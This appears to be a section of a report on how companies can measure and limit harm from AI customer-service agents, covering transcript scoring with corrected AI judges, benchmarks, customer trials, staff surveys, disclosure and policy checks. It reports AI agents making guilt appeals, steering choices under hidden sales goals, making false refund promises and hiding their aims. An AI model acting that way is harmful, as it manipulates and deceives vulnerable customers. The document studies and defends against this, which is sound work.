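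A company that is legally responsible for its agent still has to decide who inside the company should listen to the calls. If Mrs Lowther complains that the agent made her feel guilty, the complaint will probably go to the service team. The team's records may show only that the agent handled the call without an employee, that she kept her contract, and that she rated the conversation four out of five.

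## How to measure the harm

A kept contract and a good rating don't show whether the agent made Mrs Lowther feel guilty, or whether she wanted the sports channels. To find out, the company needs evidence it probably doesn't collect yet. It can score transcripts to see what the agent does, run a randomised trial to see how that affects customers, and track its staff to see how the agent changes their work.

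Each method misses something. A reader can find a guilt appeal in a transcript the day it is made, but the transcript won't show whether it worked, and agents that use more manipulative cues are not always more persuasive. A trial can show that customers of a warm agent return more products, but not which sentences led them to buy. Staff surveys can detect exhaustion, but not whether the agent caused it, because a hiring freeze or a bad winter can also exhaust staff.

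### Defining what to count

Raters need written definitions so that two people reading the same transcript reach the same verdict. The eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues chose with the help of independent experts are a good starting point. An appeal to fear, for example, has to exaggerate or invent a danger, so "You'll lose your phone number if you cancel" doesn't count if it is true. Raters also need the company's current terms to check claims like this one, and to tell false urgency from an offer that really ends tonight. They can also use the terms to check the agent's answers and promises for errors.

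A general list won't cover everything that happens on a particular company's calls. Salvi and colleagues built their list of sales techniques from the conversations themselves. Two researchers separately made notes on a small sample, grouped their notes, drafted definitions and tested them on new conversations until the list stopped changing. They then independently labelled 75 new book descriptions. Their agreement averaged 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

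Agreement was lowest, at 0.67, for flat descriptions of the books the assistant was not promoting, but these descriptions were among the best predictors of a sale. The most effective steering may therefore also be the hardest for a company to count reliably. Raters will agree that "He'd have hated to see his channels go" is a guilt appeal, but they may disagree about "You can cancel, although some people do find they miss it."

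Some harm comes from what the agent fails to do, so raters of cancellation calls should also check whether it explained how to cancel and whether it stopped selling after a clear refusal. The record of whether the contract ended should come from the account system, not from what the agent told the customer.

The company should count conversations, not single replies, because a customer who hears one guilt appeal in twenty replies has still heard it.

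The company should use a random sample of calls to estimate how common a cue is. It can take extra samples of cancellations, bereavements and calls that ended abruptly, where it expects more trouble, but it should report these separately. Otherwise the overall rate will rise because the sample contains more of the worse calls.

### Human raters and AI judges

Reading 2,000 conversations at five minutes each takes one person about 167 hours, and a proper check needs two people. Most researchers therefore use an AI judge, a language model that labels each conversation as containing a given cue or not. People still have to label some of the same conversations so the company can measure how often the judge is wrong.

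Akbulut and colleagues' judge did well on clear examples and poorly on borderline ones, which may not have a right answer. When experts labelled a small number of the borderline examples, their agreement was only 0.15 with the judge and slightly below 0 with ordinary raters, on a scale where 0 means chance. A company could reasonably report two figures, one for cues that everybody recognises and another that includes the disputed ones.

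The team had tested this judge only on political conversations, so they did not use it to count cues in the conversations about investments and supplements. A company that borrows a judge should likewise test it on its own calls before relying on it.

Two precautions make a judge more reliable. A company can count a cue only when several models find it, as Salvi and colleagues did. Their models' combined verdicts agreed with the two researchers' verdicts about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, the judge must quote the agent's false claim, and the software discards the verdict if the quotation doesn't match the transcript. A person can then check each finding in seconds.

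### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose a company samples 2,000 conversations and its judge flags 5% of them, or 100, as containing a guilt appeal. Earlier checks by people showed that the judge catches 80% of the conversations that contain one (its sensitivity) and clears 97% of those that don't (its specificity). The flagged 5% therefore mixes real cases with false alarms:

flagged share = 0.80 × true share + 0.03 × (1 − true share)

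Solving this for the true share gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 2.6%

About 52 of the 2,000 conversations contain a guilt appeal. The judge found roughly 42 of them, missed 10 and wrongly flagged 58 others. It correctly clears about 97% of conversations without a guilt appeal, but there are so many of these that more than half of its flags are false alarms. With these error rates, the raw count of flags is too high when the true share of conversations with a guilt appeal is below about 13%, and too low when it is above that.

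A different sample of 2,000 conversations would give a slightly different estimate. The standard error of the flagged share is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 2,000), or about 0.49 percentage points. Dividing by 0.77 gives a standard error of about 0.63 points for the corrected share, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.4% to 3.8%.

That interval is valid only if the company knows the judge's error rates exactly, which it never does. If the judge's true specificity were 95%, the corrected share would be zero, because false alarms alone would account for all 100 flags. Lee and colleagues give a wider interval that allows for this uncertainty. If the company had estimated the error rates from 200 conversations with a guilt appeal and 200 without, that wider interval would run from zero to about 5.5%, so the company could not be sure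 that its agent makes guilt appeals at all.

Almost all of the extra uncertainty comes from uncertainty about the judge's false-alarm rate, so people should spend most of their time labelling harmless conversations. Labelling 2,000 of these instead of 200 narrows the interval to about 1.1% to 4.3%. But people with time for that could read the original sample themselves and get an interval of about 1.9% to 3.3%, if they make no mistakes. An AI judge may therefore save no work on a single measurement of something rare. It saves work when the company uses it every month, or uses it to choose which calls people should read.

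Finding 200 real guilt appeals is also difficult, because at a rate of 2.6%, people would have to read about 7,700 random conversations. Reading only the conversations the judge has flagged is faster, but it makes the judge seem to catch every guilt appeal, because the test leaves out the ones it missed. The company could have people write some examples, but those may be easier for the judge to catch than real ones.

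### Comparing two agents

The correction still works if guilt appeals become more or less common, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. But those rates may differ between two agents that a company is comparing. Suppose a warm agent and a plain one both make guilt appeals in 2.6% of conversations, but the judge sometimes mistakes sympathy for a guilt appeal, so its specificity is 97% for the plain agent and 94% for the warm one. The judge will flag about 7.9% of the warm agent's conversations. If the company corrects this figure using the plain agent's error rates, it will get 6.4%, and the warm agent will seem to make guilt appeals more than twice as often as the plain one.

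*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this mistake can reverse a comparison. In a test on biology questions, using the same error rates for two language models made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. The judges in that test were much weaker than the one in the example above. The distortion grows as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.77 in the example) approaches zero, so a better judge gives some protection. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each model before relying on shared ones. To do this, a company would need to have people label conversations from both agents, and repeat the labelling when a supplier changes the underlying model.

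### What benchmarks can add

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that researchers run on many models. It can help a company choose a model or spot a problem before customers do.

For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts intended to provoke six kinds of "dark pattern", or design that manipulates users. They gave each prompt once to 14 models, and AI judges found the dark pattern in 48% of the answers on average, with individual models ranging from 30% to 61%. The most common kind was "sneaking" (79%), in which a model changes the meaning of a text while correcting or rephrasing it, and the least common was sycophancy (13%).

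These figures are weak evidence of how a broadband company's agent would behave. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were written to provoke failure. In the "user retention" category, for example, a lonely user asks for a friend to talk to, and the model fails if it tries to foster a sense of friendship. "Brand bias" means favouring the model developer's own products, not a particular television package. Kran and colleagues also could not test the private system prompts that companies add, where a retention target would appear. The AI judges agreed well with people about harmful content but only moderately about sneaking, which was the most common finding, so that result is among the least certain.

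*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 measures of good or harmful behaviour. Ten leading models were tested in six-turn conversations, rather than on single answers, with a language model playing the user. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. In 83.3% of the conversations that experts reviewed, a majority of the experts agreed with the AI judge. The simulated users were again trying to make the models fail, and the benchmark doesn't measure what happens to real users afterwards.

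Companies may find ImpactBench's method more useful than its scores. Outside experts can submit a new measure by describing a situation, the behaviour to look for, and examples of answers with and without it. A company could write a measure of whether the agent tells customers how to cancel when they ask. ImpactBench also runs each situation twice, once with a teenager and once with an adult. A company could do the same with a bereaved customer and one who is moving house.

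KnownLieBench, the test in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, is the closest to customer service and probably the best model for a company's own tests. It contains 112 cases on matters such as refunds, cancellations and debts, each with a written rule that determines what the customer is owed. In 48 of them, the correct answer is to refuse the customer. These cases prevent an agent from scoring well by agreeing to everything, and they reveal whether the judge treats every refusal as a lie. The simulated customers begin with high, medium or low trust in the agent, and trusting ones are less likely to check its claims. A company could replace the rules with its own contract terms and run the test before each change to its agent.

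### Why simulated customers mislead

Testing an agent on simulated customers is cheap and hurts nobody if the agent behaves badly, but the results can be very different from those with real people. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative cues more than twice as often with simulated participants as with real ones, whether or not it was instructed to use them. A company that relied on the simulation would have overestimated how often the model manipulates real customers.

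The researchers attribute the gap to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. They had told each simulated participant how knowledgeable and resistant to be. A real customer may give in or hang up, but a language model playing a resistant customer may keep arguing until the test ends, which gives the agent more occasions to apply pressure.

Simulation could also hide problems. A simulated widow asks to cancel in complete sentences, but a real one may start with a story about the television and never use the word "cancel". The simulated customer also has no money to lose, so her decision to stay is not evidence that the agent would persuade a real customer.

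The simulation did rank the conditions correctly, because instructions to manipulate raised the rate with both simulated and real participants. Simulated customers are therefore reasonable for comparing two versions of an agent, but not for estimating how many real customers encounter a cue or are harmed by it.

### A trial with real customers

To measure how an agent's warmth affects customers, a company can randomly assign some customers to a warm agent and others to a plain one. Both agents should run on the same model, follow the same rules, make the same offers and be able to take the same actions. If only the warm agent can waive fees, the trial will measure the effect of waived fees as well as warmth.

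The company should assign each customer, rather than each call, to an agent, so that someone who rings twice gets the same one. It should also count everyone it assigned, including people who hung up or demanded an employee. Leaving these people out will make the warm agent look better if it drives away its angriest callers in the first minute.

Warmth may be harmless on its own but harmful when it serves a sales target, as in the two versions of "There's no rush at all". A trial can test this with four groups, using a warm agent and a plain agent, each with and without a retention target. If the target reduces successful cancellations by two percentage points for the plain agent and five for the warm one, warmth has increased the target's effect.

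Containment and satisfaction are poor main outcomes because both can improve as service gets worse. Better ones include the following:

- **Returns**, including contracts that customers withdraw from soon after agreeing to them.
- **Cancellations**, counted among customers who asked to cancel. A fall in the total could mean that they found a better deal or that the agent wore them down. It is more informative to count how many of their contracts ended, and how many of those who stayed asked again within two months.
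- **Complaints**, sorted by someone who doesn't know which agent the customer had.
- **Later regret**, which the company should measure after the first bill has arrived.
- **Awareness of steering**, which it can measure by asking which option the agent seemed to favour and comparing the answers with its instructions.

A company could measure regret by sending every customer a neutral summary of all the options two weeks after the call and letting them switch for free. This would improve on the keep-or-cash test in the bookshop experiment. Many customers won't read the summary, so the number who switch will understate regret in both groups being compared, but a difference between the groups would still be informative. The company will lose some sales, but only from customers who prefer another option when they see them side by side.

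Measures of awareness need a comparison too, because some people suspect bias where there is none. They are also a poor substitute for measuring what people do. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a presentation with an assistant that used dark patterns. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, and 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. Brief warnings during the conversation reduced how often people followed the steered recommendations from 71.7% to 53.7%, but did not make them noticeably more likely to flag a message or report being aware of manipulation. Each group had only about 30 people, so the effect's size is uncertain. A company that surveyed only awareness could still have concluded that the warnings did nothing.

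### How many customers a trial needs

Suppose 6% of the plain agent's customers return what they bought, and the company wants to know if the warm agent raises this to 7%. By convention, a trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size (its power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level). These two choices correspond to the values 0.84 and 1.96 in the standard formula for each group:

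(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.06 × 0.94 + 0.07 × 0.93) ÷ (0.07 − 0.06)² ≈ 9,500

The trial therefore needs about 19,000 customers in total. With 2,000 per group, it would miss the rise about three times in four, and the company might announce that warmth is safe. Larger effects can be detected with far fewer people. Salvi and colleagues planned for 400 people per group to detect a difference of about 10 points. Rare outcomes require larger groups, and detecting a rise in complaints from 1% to 1.2% would take roughly 43,000 customers per group.

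Even a one-percentage-point rise in the return rate would mean 10,000 more returns for a company that sells to a million people a year.

### Customers who are vulnerable

An average across all customers can hide harm to those least able to deal with it. The company should therefore report results separately for people who are bereaved, ill, in debt or struggling with the language. It should identify them from information it held before the call, not from what they tell the agent. A warm agent may lead more people to mention an illness, so its "vulnerable" group would include many people with milder troubles. The two agents' vulnerable groups would then no longer be comparable, and the warm agent could look safer than it is.

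Sample size is a bigger obstacle. If one customer in twenty is vulnerable, a trial would need 190,000 people per group to detect the same one-point rise among vulnerable customers alone, and few companies can manage that. A smaller company could look for larger effects, combine results over several months, or have people read every transcript from vulnerable customers, since there are relatively few such customers.

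Checking many outcomes in many groups will also produce false alarms. With ten outcomes and six kinds of customer there are 60 comparisons, and about three would be statistically significant by chance. The company should write down its main outcome and its most important groups before it starts.

Results from one product or country may not apply to another. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model was most persuasive about investments and least persuasive about health supplements. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The difference between topics may have come partly from the comparison group, which read cards instead of talking to the AI. The health cards were unusually persuasive, so the AI had less room to do better. Similarly, a warm agent will look harmless when compared with a plain one that pressures customers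 just as much.

A company also must not deliberately harm people in the trial. It can compare an agent it already uses or plans to use with a plainer one, but it should not build a more manipulative version for the trial. Before starting, it should decide what level of complaints or failed cancellations would make it stop early.

### Measuring the effect on staff

Researchers have already developed and tested questionnaires for most of what a company needs to ask its employees:

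| Subject | Questionnaire | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Burnout | Maslach Burnout Inventory (1981) | Exhaustion, detachment from the people one serves, and a sense of achievement |
| Burnout | Copenhagen Burnout Inventory (2005) | Exhaustion in general, from work, and from dealing with clients |
| Emotional labour | Brotheridge and Lee's Emotional Labour Scale (2003) | How often and how intensely employees display emotions, and whether they fake them or try to feel them |
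| Customer incivility | Wilson and Holmvall's Incivility from Customers Scale (2013) | How often customers are rude |
| Customer stress | Dormann and Zapf's scales of customer-related stressors (2004) | Verbal aggression, excessive or unclear expectations, and unpleasant customers |

The Copenhagen questionnaire is well suited to measuring this harm because its questions about clients can help separate strain caused by difficult callers from strain caused by a bad manager or a long commute. Dormann and Zapf's questions about expectations could show whether customers arrive expecting things the AI should not have promised. All of these questionnaires are better for comparing groups over time than for diagnosing one employee.

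Survey answers mean little without a baseline, so the company should survey staff at least twice before introducing the AI agent. A single survey might fall in an unusual week, such as the week of a price rise. The company should also record the number of difficult calls per shift, the time between those calls, and how many callers had already failed to get help from the AI agent. If exhaustion rises along with the number of difficult calls, the AI agent is a more plausible cause than if only exhaustion rises.

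A staggered rollout can separate the agent's effects from everything else that changed that year, which comparing staff before and after the launch can't do. Suppose a company has 12 teams and introduces the agent to three of them each quarter, in random order. In the second quarter, six teams have it and six are waiting, and a price rise or a flu outbreak should affect both groups about equally. Random order is also fairer than starting with the teams whose managers are keenest, and every team gets the agent in the end.

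For this to work, each team needs its own supply of calls. If all 12 share one queue, an AI that answers the easy calls also changes the work of the teams still waiting for it, and the comparison will show no difference even if everyone is worse off. The company could route calls by region or product during the trial.

Employees in the same team share a manager and a rota, so their answers tend to be similar. With 20 people per team and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates' answers, 240 employees provide only about as much information as 123 unconnected ones. A company with four teams probably can't run a convincing trial of this kind, and should rely more on interviews and on changes in the mix of calls.

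### Turnover and sick leave

Companies already have figures for turnover and sick leave, but both can be misleading measures of strain. Employees who fear that AI will replace them may quit before that happens, or may stay in a job that exhausts them because few other employers are hiring. They may also come to work ill, so sick leave can fall as stress rises.

Turnover distorts the survey results as well. Imagine 100 employees, of whom 80 score 2 for exhaustion on a scale from 0 to 6 and 20 score 5. The average is 2.6. After the company introduces the agent, 10 of those who scored 5 resign and everyone else's score rises by 0.2. The average falls to 2.5, although every remaining employee is more exhausted than before. To avoid this, the company should follow the same people over time, report how many left and their last scores, and ask those who leave why they did.

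Measurement should also include outsourced staff. Otherwise, a company could move the hardest calls to a contractor and see its figures improve. The contractor may hold the records for these staff.

### When measurement becomes surveillance

The transcripts that reveal pressure on Mrs Lowther also contain details of her husband's death, her finances and how she spends her evenings. A team auditing the agent doesn't need her name or account number, and it rarely needs every call. The company can take a sample of transcripts, remove identifying details, limit who may read it and delete it after the audit. Removing names is not enough, because a caller may mention a street, an employer and a date of death in one sentence, and together these could identify the caller.

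Sending transcripts to an outside AI judge gives another company access to them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues chose a freely available model for detecting dark patterns partly because people could eventually run it on their own devices. A company could run its judge on its own computers, though the judge might be less accurate.

The results need protection too. A list of bereaved or indebted customers helps an auditor check that the agent treats them fairly, but a sales team could use the same list to target them. The company should keep the list away from sales staff and the agent. It should attach scores to a version of the agent, not to a customer's record.

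Employees have a similar reason to worry, because software that counts an AI's guilt appeals can also count a person's cushion words. Staff whose bonuses already depend on sentiment scores won't assume a new system is harmless. The audit of the AI agent can stop at the handover, before the employee speaks. To compare the agent with human retention calls, the company can remove employees' names and publish only the overall rate.

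Staff surveys also depend on trust. Exhausted employees may say they are fine if they think a manager will see their answers. An outside researcher or occupational health service could collect the answers and report only on groups of, say, ten or more. Following the same people over time requires codes that link their answers, and the outside body should hold those codes. Managers whose bonuses depend on low burnout scores have a reason to discourage honest answers, and the survey will become less accurate just as the company starts to rely on it.

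### Measures and warning signs

A small company could start with the account records and a sample of cancellation calls, and add the larger comparisons later.

| Harm | Measure | Comparison | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust | Trust ratings and problems solved | Warm and plain agents | Trust rises but problems solved do not |
| Steered choices | Returns, and switches after a neutral summary | Agents with and without a sales target | More customers return or switch |
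| Emotional pressure | Conversations with a manipulative cue, corrected for judge errors | Previous version of the agent, and human retention calls | Cues increase after a new model or target |
| Blocked cancellations | Requests to cancel that ended the contract | Warm and plain agents | Customers have to ask again |
| Wrong answers | Answers and promises checked against the contract | The same question from calm and distressed customers | More errors for distressed customers |
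| Attachment | Frequent contact without a problem to solve | The same customers before launch | A few customers call far more often |
| Harder work for staff | Difficult calls per shift, and customer incivility | Teams still waiting for the agent | Total calls fall but difficult ones rise |
| Burnout | Exhaustion scores for the same employees over time | Their own baseline, and waiting teams | Scores rise, or the most exhausted leave |

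## What organisations can do to limit the harm

A company that finds guilt appeals in its transcripts, or cancellations that never went through, can change the agent, the rules governing it or the jobs of the staff who work with it. Researchers have tested several ways to change what customers hear, but the measures for handovers, staff and management are mostly reasonable proposals inferred from evidence about the harms.

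### Disclosing the AI and its instructions

The simplest safeguard against misplaced trust is to tell customers at the start that they are talking to an AI, but this probably does little to weaken persuasion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults chat with a bot that argued for a political policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among those who saw no label and by 13.1 among those who saw a prominent one. Almost everyone in the unlabelled group realised they were talking to a chatbot, so a label would have given them no new information. Customers on the phone may be less sure whether they are talking to an AI.

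A third group saw a card that also quoted the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. In this group, support rose by only 6.3 points. The card reduced the bot's influence far more than "Sponsored" labels did in the bookshop experiment. However, much of this effect may have come from the quoted order, since reading it would put most people on their guard. An honest company's notice would contain no such order and might have less effect.

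On Mrs Lowther's call, the notice could be: "I've been set up to offer you a discount before I cancel. You can say no, and I'll cancel today." This wording is a proposal, but the idea behind it has been tested. The company would probably lose some goodwill, because people who read the chatbot's instructions rated it five points colder out of 100 and judged the campaign behind it more harshly. Companies should probably change any instructions they would be embarrassed to read aloud.

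An agent should also answer truthfully when a customer asks whether it is human. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that how often voice and text systems do this varies widely by model, so a company should test for it before launch and after every change of model. If the findings from the robot experiments apply to AI agents, an agent that mentions something only software can do might make customers less likely to dehumanise staff.

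Sales teams may object that telling customers they are talking to an AI reduces sales. *Machines vs. Humans*, a 2019 field experiment with more than 6,200 customers, supports this objection. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient employees in sales calls, but disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%.

Later results on disclosure are less alarming. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) found that disclosure lowered response rates by about 11% among 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) tested Javo, a sales agent that introduced itself as an AI, on 100 websites. On the 20 sites with staffed chat, 11.26% of people who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with an employee.

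These studies measured different things, so they don't prove that customers have become more accepting. People who open a chat on a shopping site also differ from people who receive an unexpected sales call. Tannenbaum runs the company that makes Javo, and the statistics were not independently reviewed. But if a company's sales do depend on customers not knowing they are talking to a machine, the company has a reason to tell them.

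### Warnings at the moment of pressure

In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) found that talking avatars, including a beluga whale, led people to choose greener products in an on-screen task. They recommend that commercial avatars disclose their sponsors and persuasive aims, ask for consent to personalised persuasion and give people an easy way to decline. They did not test these safeguards, but they cite the *AI Watchdog* experiment, in which brief warnings during a conversation made people less likely to follow an AI's steering.

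In that experiment, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate model detected a manipulative message. The dog then showed a short question for the user to think about, which they could dismiss. One manipulative message promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative. Half of the people who saw no warnings chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings.

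Requiring people to write a reply before continuing did not have the stronger effect that Poonsiriwong and colleagues expected. These people followed 63% of the recommendations, not significantly fewer than the 71.7% among people with no warning. Briefing people about manipulation beforehand had no clear effect either. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from either method, and nobody had to pay for the worse hotel.

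Alarm fatigue is a serious objection to such warnings. The dismissable version produced an average of about 13 warnings in 28 messages, including about four on messages not marked as manipulative in the script. Real service agents should be manipulative less often, which would raise the proportion of false alarms. If 9% of an agent's messages contained a manipulative cue and the detector kept the same error rates, nearly three-quarters of its warnings would be false, and customers would soon learn to dismiss them.

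It is better for a company to stop its agent from sending guilt appeals than to warn customers about them. Software that can detect a guilt appeal in time to warn Mrs Lowther can also block it, and a false alarm then leads only to an unnecessary rewrite that she never sees. Warnings make more sense in a tool that customers run independently of the company, which is the use Poonsiriwong and colleagues have in mind.

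### Banning pressure tactics

A company can give its agent a list of forbidden tactics and filter out replies that still use them. The eight cues in the Google DeepMind study and the six farewell tactics from companion apps are a good start. The list should include "before you go, I want to say one more thing", because users didn't penalise the apps for it. De Freitas also found that needy or coercive replies made people think the company faced a greater risk of legal action.

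Instructing a model not to deceive is not enough on its own, because the model in the Google DeepMind study still used some of the cues when given such an instruction.

In the website trial, Tannenbaum used instructions and filters to stop false urgency, false scarcity, invented discounts, invented reviews and attempts to shame customers for declining. Auditors checked a random sample of 2,000 conversations for each model. They found forbidden pressure in 0.01% of Javo's messages (roughly one message) and 0.05% of those from a general-purpose model under the same rules (roughly three). Both rates are very low, and with so few cases the difference between the models could be due to chance. The trial had no version without the ban, so it can't show how much the ban contributed.

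An agent can sell without these tactics. Revenue per visitor was 10% higher with Javo than with no agent, and returns and complaints did not rise. Honesty also seems to reduce performance in simulated sales only slightly. Training Javo not to invent offers or product claims, and to hand over on request, lowered its sales score from 7.13 to 7.01 out of 10, while its success rate on retail service tasks with company rules rose from 58% to 73%.

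An agent can avoid every tactic on a forbidden list and still give a lukewarm description of the option the company dislikes. Organisations could reasonably also require the agent to give the same facts, such as the monthly price, contract length and what the customer would lose, in the same order for every option. This proposal is based on the finding that the bookshop assistants steered people largely by underselling the alternatives. It would make some calls longer and more boring.

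### Matching the tone to the call

The right tone depends on why the customer is calling. If the customer is calling about a death, the agent can briefly say it is sorry and then explain what happens next. An angry customer should get a plain, quick response, and someone asking about a bill doesn't need small talk. Experiments support parts of this advice, but the full set of rules is a proposal.

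*Socially Fluent, Socially Awkward* (Dharmaputri, Nagpal and colleagues, 2026) found in four experiments that small talk from a commercial AI made people less satisfied. The effect was about half a standard deviation in two of the experiments, and people found the conversations awkward. This may reassure companies that worry customers will find an agent cold without small talk. People responded better to small talk related to the purchase, such as asking someone buying a coffee machine what coffee they like, than to talk about the flu season. That comparison did not include a version without small talk, so it doesn't show that relevant small talk is better than none.

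Other researchers advise the opposite. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief from a Portuguese university, recommends telling customers before the conversation that they will be talking to a bot, then using emojis, humour and personalisation to protect trust and sales. This might suit someone buying trainers, but it would be inappropriate for Mrs Lowther. Pulipaka and colleagues also showed, with a prompt they wrote, that an agent can be warm without agreeing with customers' mistakes.

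An agent often doesn't need emotion detection to choose its tone. When Mrs Lowther says that her husband has died, her words are better evidence than a guess from her voice. Yifan Yu studied customers who exaggerate their anger, using a mathematical model rather than a field test. Based on that model, he advises companies to limit how far they rely on emotional data and to make decisions that are fair and easy to explain (The Daily Upside's *Why Customer Service Needs Less Emotionally Savvy AI*). He would leave the judging of tone and complicated feelings to people.

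### Checking promises before customers hear them

To prevent a false promise like the £80 refund, a company can check what the agent is about to do or say against the company's rules. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested this in simulated airline service. Before the agent could change a booking or issue compensation, a second model read the whole conversation and the policy, then either allowed the action or explained what was missing. The share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 46% to 58% with GPT 5.4, and from 72% to 78% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

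The second model needs access to the conversation. When the researchers withheld it, the model approved no legitimate changes because it had no way to check whether the customer had agreed. An older kind of guard that checks only the details of the proposed action lowered Claude's score from 72% to 58%, mostly by blocking legitimate requests. This is a serious problem for customers, because wrongly blocking a cancellation does them as much harm as a retention script.

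*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) went further by guiding the agent through each step of a procedure. Across simulated airline, retail and telecoms service, the same measure of reliability rose from 42% to 62%. Telecoms improved most, from 19% to 61%.

PolicyGuard checks actions that change a record, so an agent could still promise Mrs Lowther £80. To prevent that, an organisation has to check the reply itself. The filter in Tannenbaum's trial compared prices, discounts and policy statements with each site's data before customers saw them. On the phone, such a check would add a pause, which the agent could cover by saying "Let me check that for you."

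Asking a model to check its own draft is cheaper than training it to stick to verifiable facts, but less effective. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, built a support agent for customers of a referral programme. In their tests on past conversations, self-checking reduced the share of GPT-5.5's answers with an unsupported claim or broken rule from 17.5% to 15.8%, but made the model slightly worse at addressing customers' needs. The share was 8.6% for a smaller model that the team had trained to stick to verifiable facts.

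*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger improvement. In a simulation based on 100 support conversations, LinkedIn's basic systems made unsupported claims in about 5% of answers, compared with under 0.1% for its full agent. Strict rules required the full agent to answer from the company's help articles whenever a relevant one existed. An answer that matches an article can still be wrong if the article is out of date.

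A check also fails when it lacks the relevant facts. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes agents that take actions that look reasonable but break a rule because the agents can't see the information they need. For example, an agent might refund a fee that another department had already refunded. To catch this, the checker needs access to that department's records, which may cost more than the checker itself.

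### Keeping sales goals out of complaints and hardship

An agent that handles complaints, bereavements and missed payments should have no sales target. For those calls, the company can remove the retention goal from the system prompt, disable the tools that create offers and leave the results out of the sales figures. It should also withhold notes of the conversations from the sales team.

This separation is a proposal, but tests with simulated customers support the reasoning behind it. Jiang and colleagues found that a hidden company goal led most models to push the company's option, especially on customers who mentioned distress or money worries.

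The company will lose some renewals, including some that customers would have welcomed. Mrs Lowther, for example, might be glad of cheaper broadband. The agent can tell her once that cheaper options exist, then complete the cancellation she asked for. She can ask about those options when she is ready.

Ending offers on cancellation calls that involve bereavement or hardship should lose few sales. If 2% of cancellation calls are of this kind, the organisation would lose about 2% of the contracts that offers currently save. The loss would be larger only if these customers accepted offers more often than others or had more valuable contracts. If they do accept more often, their distress may be the reason.

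The sales team should not decide what counts as hardship, since it has a reason to define the term narrowly. For ordinary cancellations, a fair rule would let the agent make one offer, immediately, and require it to cancel if the customer declines.

### Handing over to a person

Customers should be able to reach an employee by asking once, at any point, without giving a reason. This protects people the agent can't help and makes customers less likely to be angry when they reach an employee. The agents in Tannenbaum's trial had to hand over on request, and auditors checked whether they did, but the trial did not measure the rule's effect separately. The main evidence for an easy route to a person is therefore that customers overwhelmingly want one and that Korean staff describe how angry people become without it.

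Letting callers choose to speak to a person means more calls for staff, including some that the agent could have solved. A company can limit this extra work by telling callers how long the wait is and offering to ring them back, but it should not hide the option to speak to a person. Giving more calls to AI need not mean more unresolved problems. In a randomised test by Stoianov and colleagues, 80.8% of conversations with their agent closed without an employee, compared with 63.3% for an older bot. Customers who used the new agent were also less likely to contact the company again within 48 hours (28.9% against 34.1%).

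Employees also need to know what happened before the handover. A useful handover note would list what the customer wants, what the agent has tried and anything it promised. For Mrs Lowther, it might read: "Husband died. Wants to cancel the contract. Agent said she would get £80 back, which the contract doesn't allow." The employee would then know about the false promise before Mrs Lowther mentioned it.

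This is a proposal, and its main risk is an inaccurate summary. The agent could read the note to the customer before the transfer so that she can correct it. The note should leave out guesses about her mood and remarks about lonely evenings, because an employee doesn't need them to cancel a contract.

The agent should offer a handover before the customer asks in some calls, for example when the customer mentions a death, a serious illness or missed payments, or keeps repeating the same request. Missing information is another good reason to offer one. In Stoianov and colleagues' records, the agent's sources didn't fully support about a quarter of the factual claims in employees' replies, often because the relevant customer records were missing or incomplete.

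Detected distress is a weaker trigger, because the software will raise many false alarms and miss people who sound calm. When the software detects distress, the agent could ask, "Would you rather talk to a person about this?" A false alarm would then waste a few seconds, whereas an automatic transfer could put someone who only wanted to cancel into a queue. The alert should come early, because the chats Alibaba's employees took over after such an alert had already gone wrong. The offer should not replace an answer the agent can give, such as whether a policy covers chemotherapy.

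### Protecting staff

The protections for staff are proposals based on how their work changes. If an AI agent takes the easy calls, employees lose the short breaks those calls provided, so the company should give them time to recover after hard ones. A three-minute break after each 12-minute call would increase the time per call by a quarter. If AI-suggested replies also shortened the call by a tenth, the increase would be only 15%. Employees should be able to take the break when they need it, because a long call about a tariff may be less tiring than a short one about a death.

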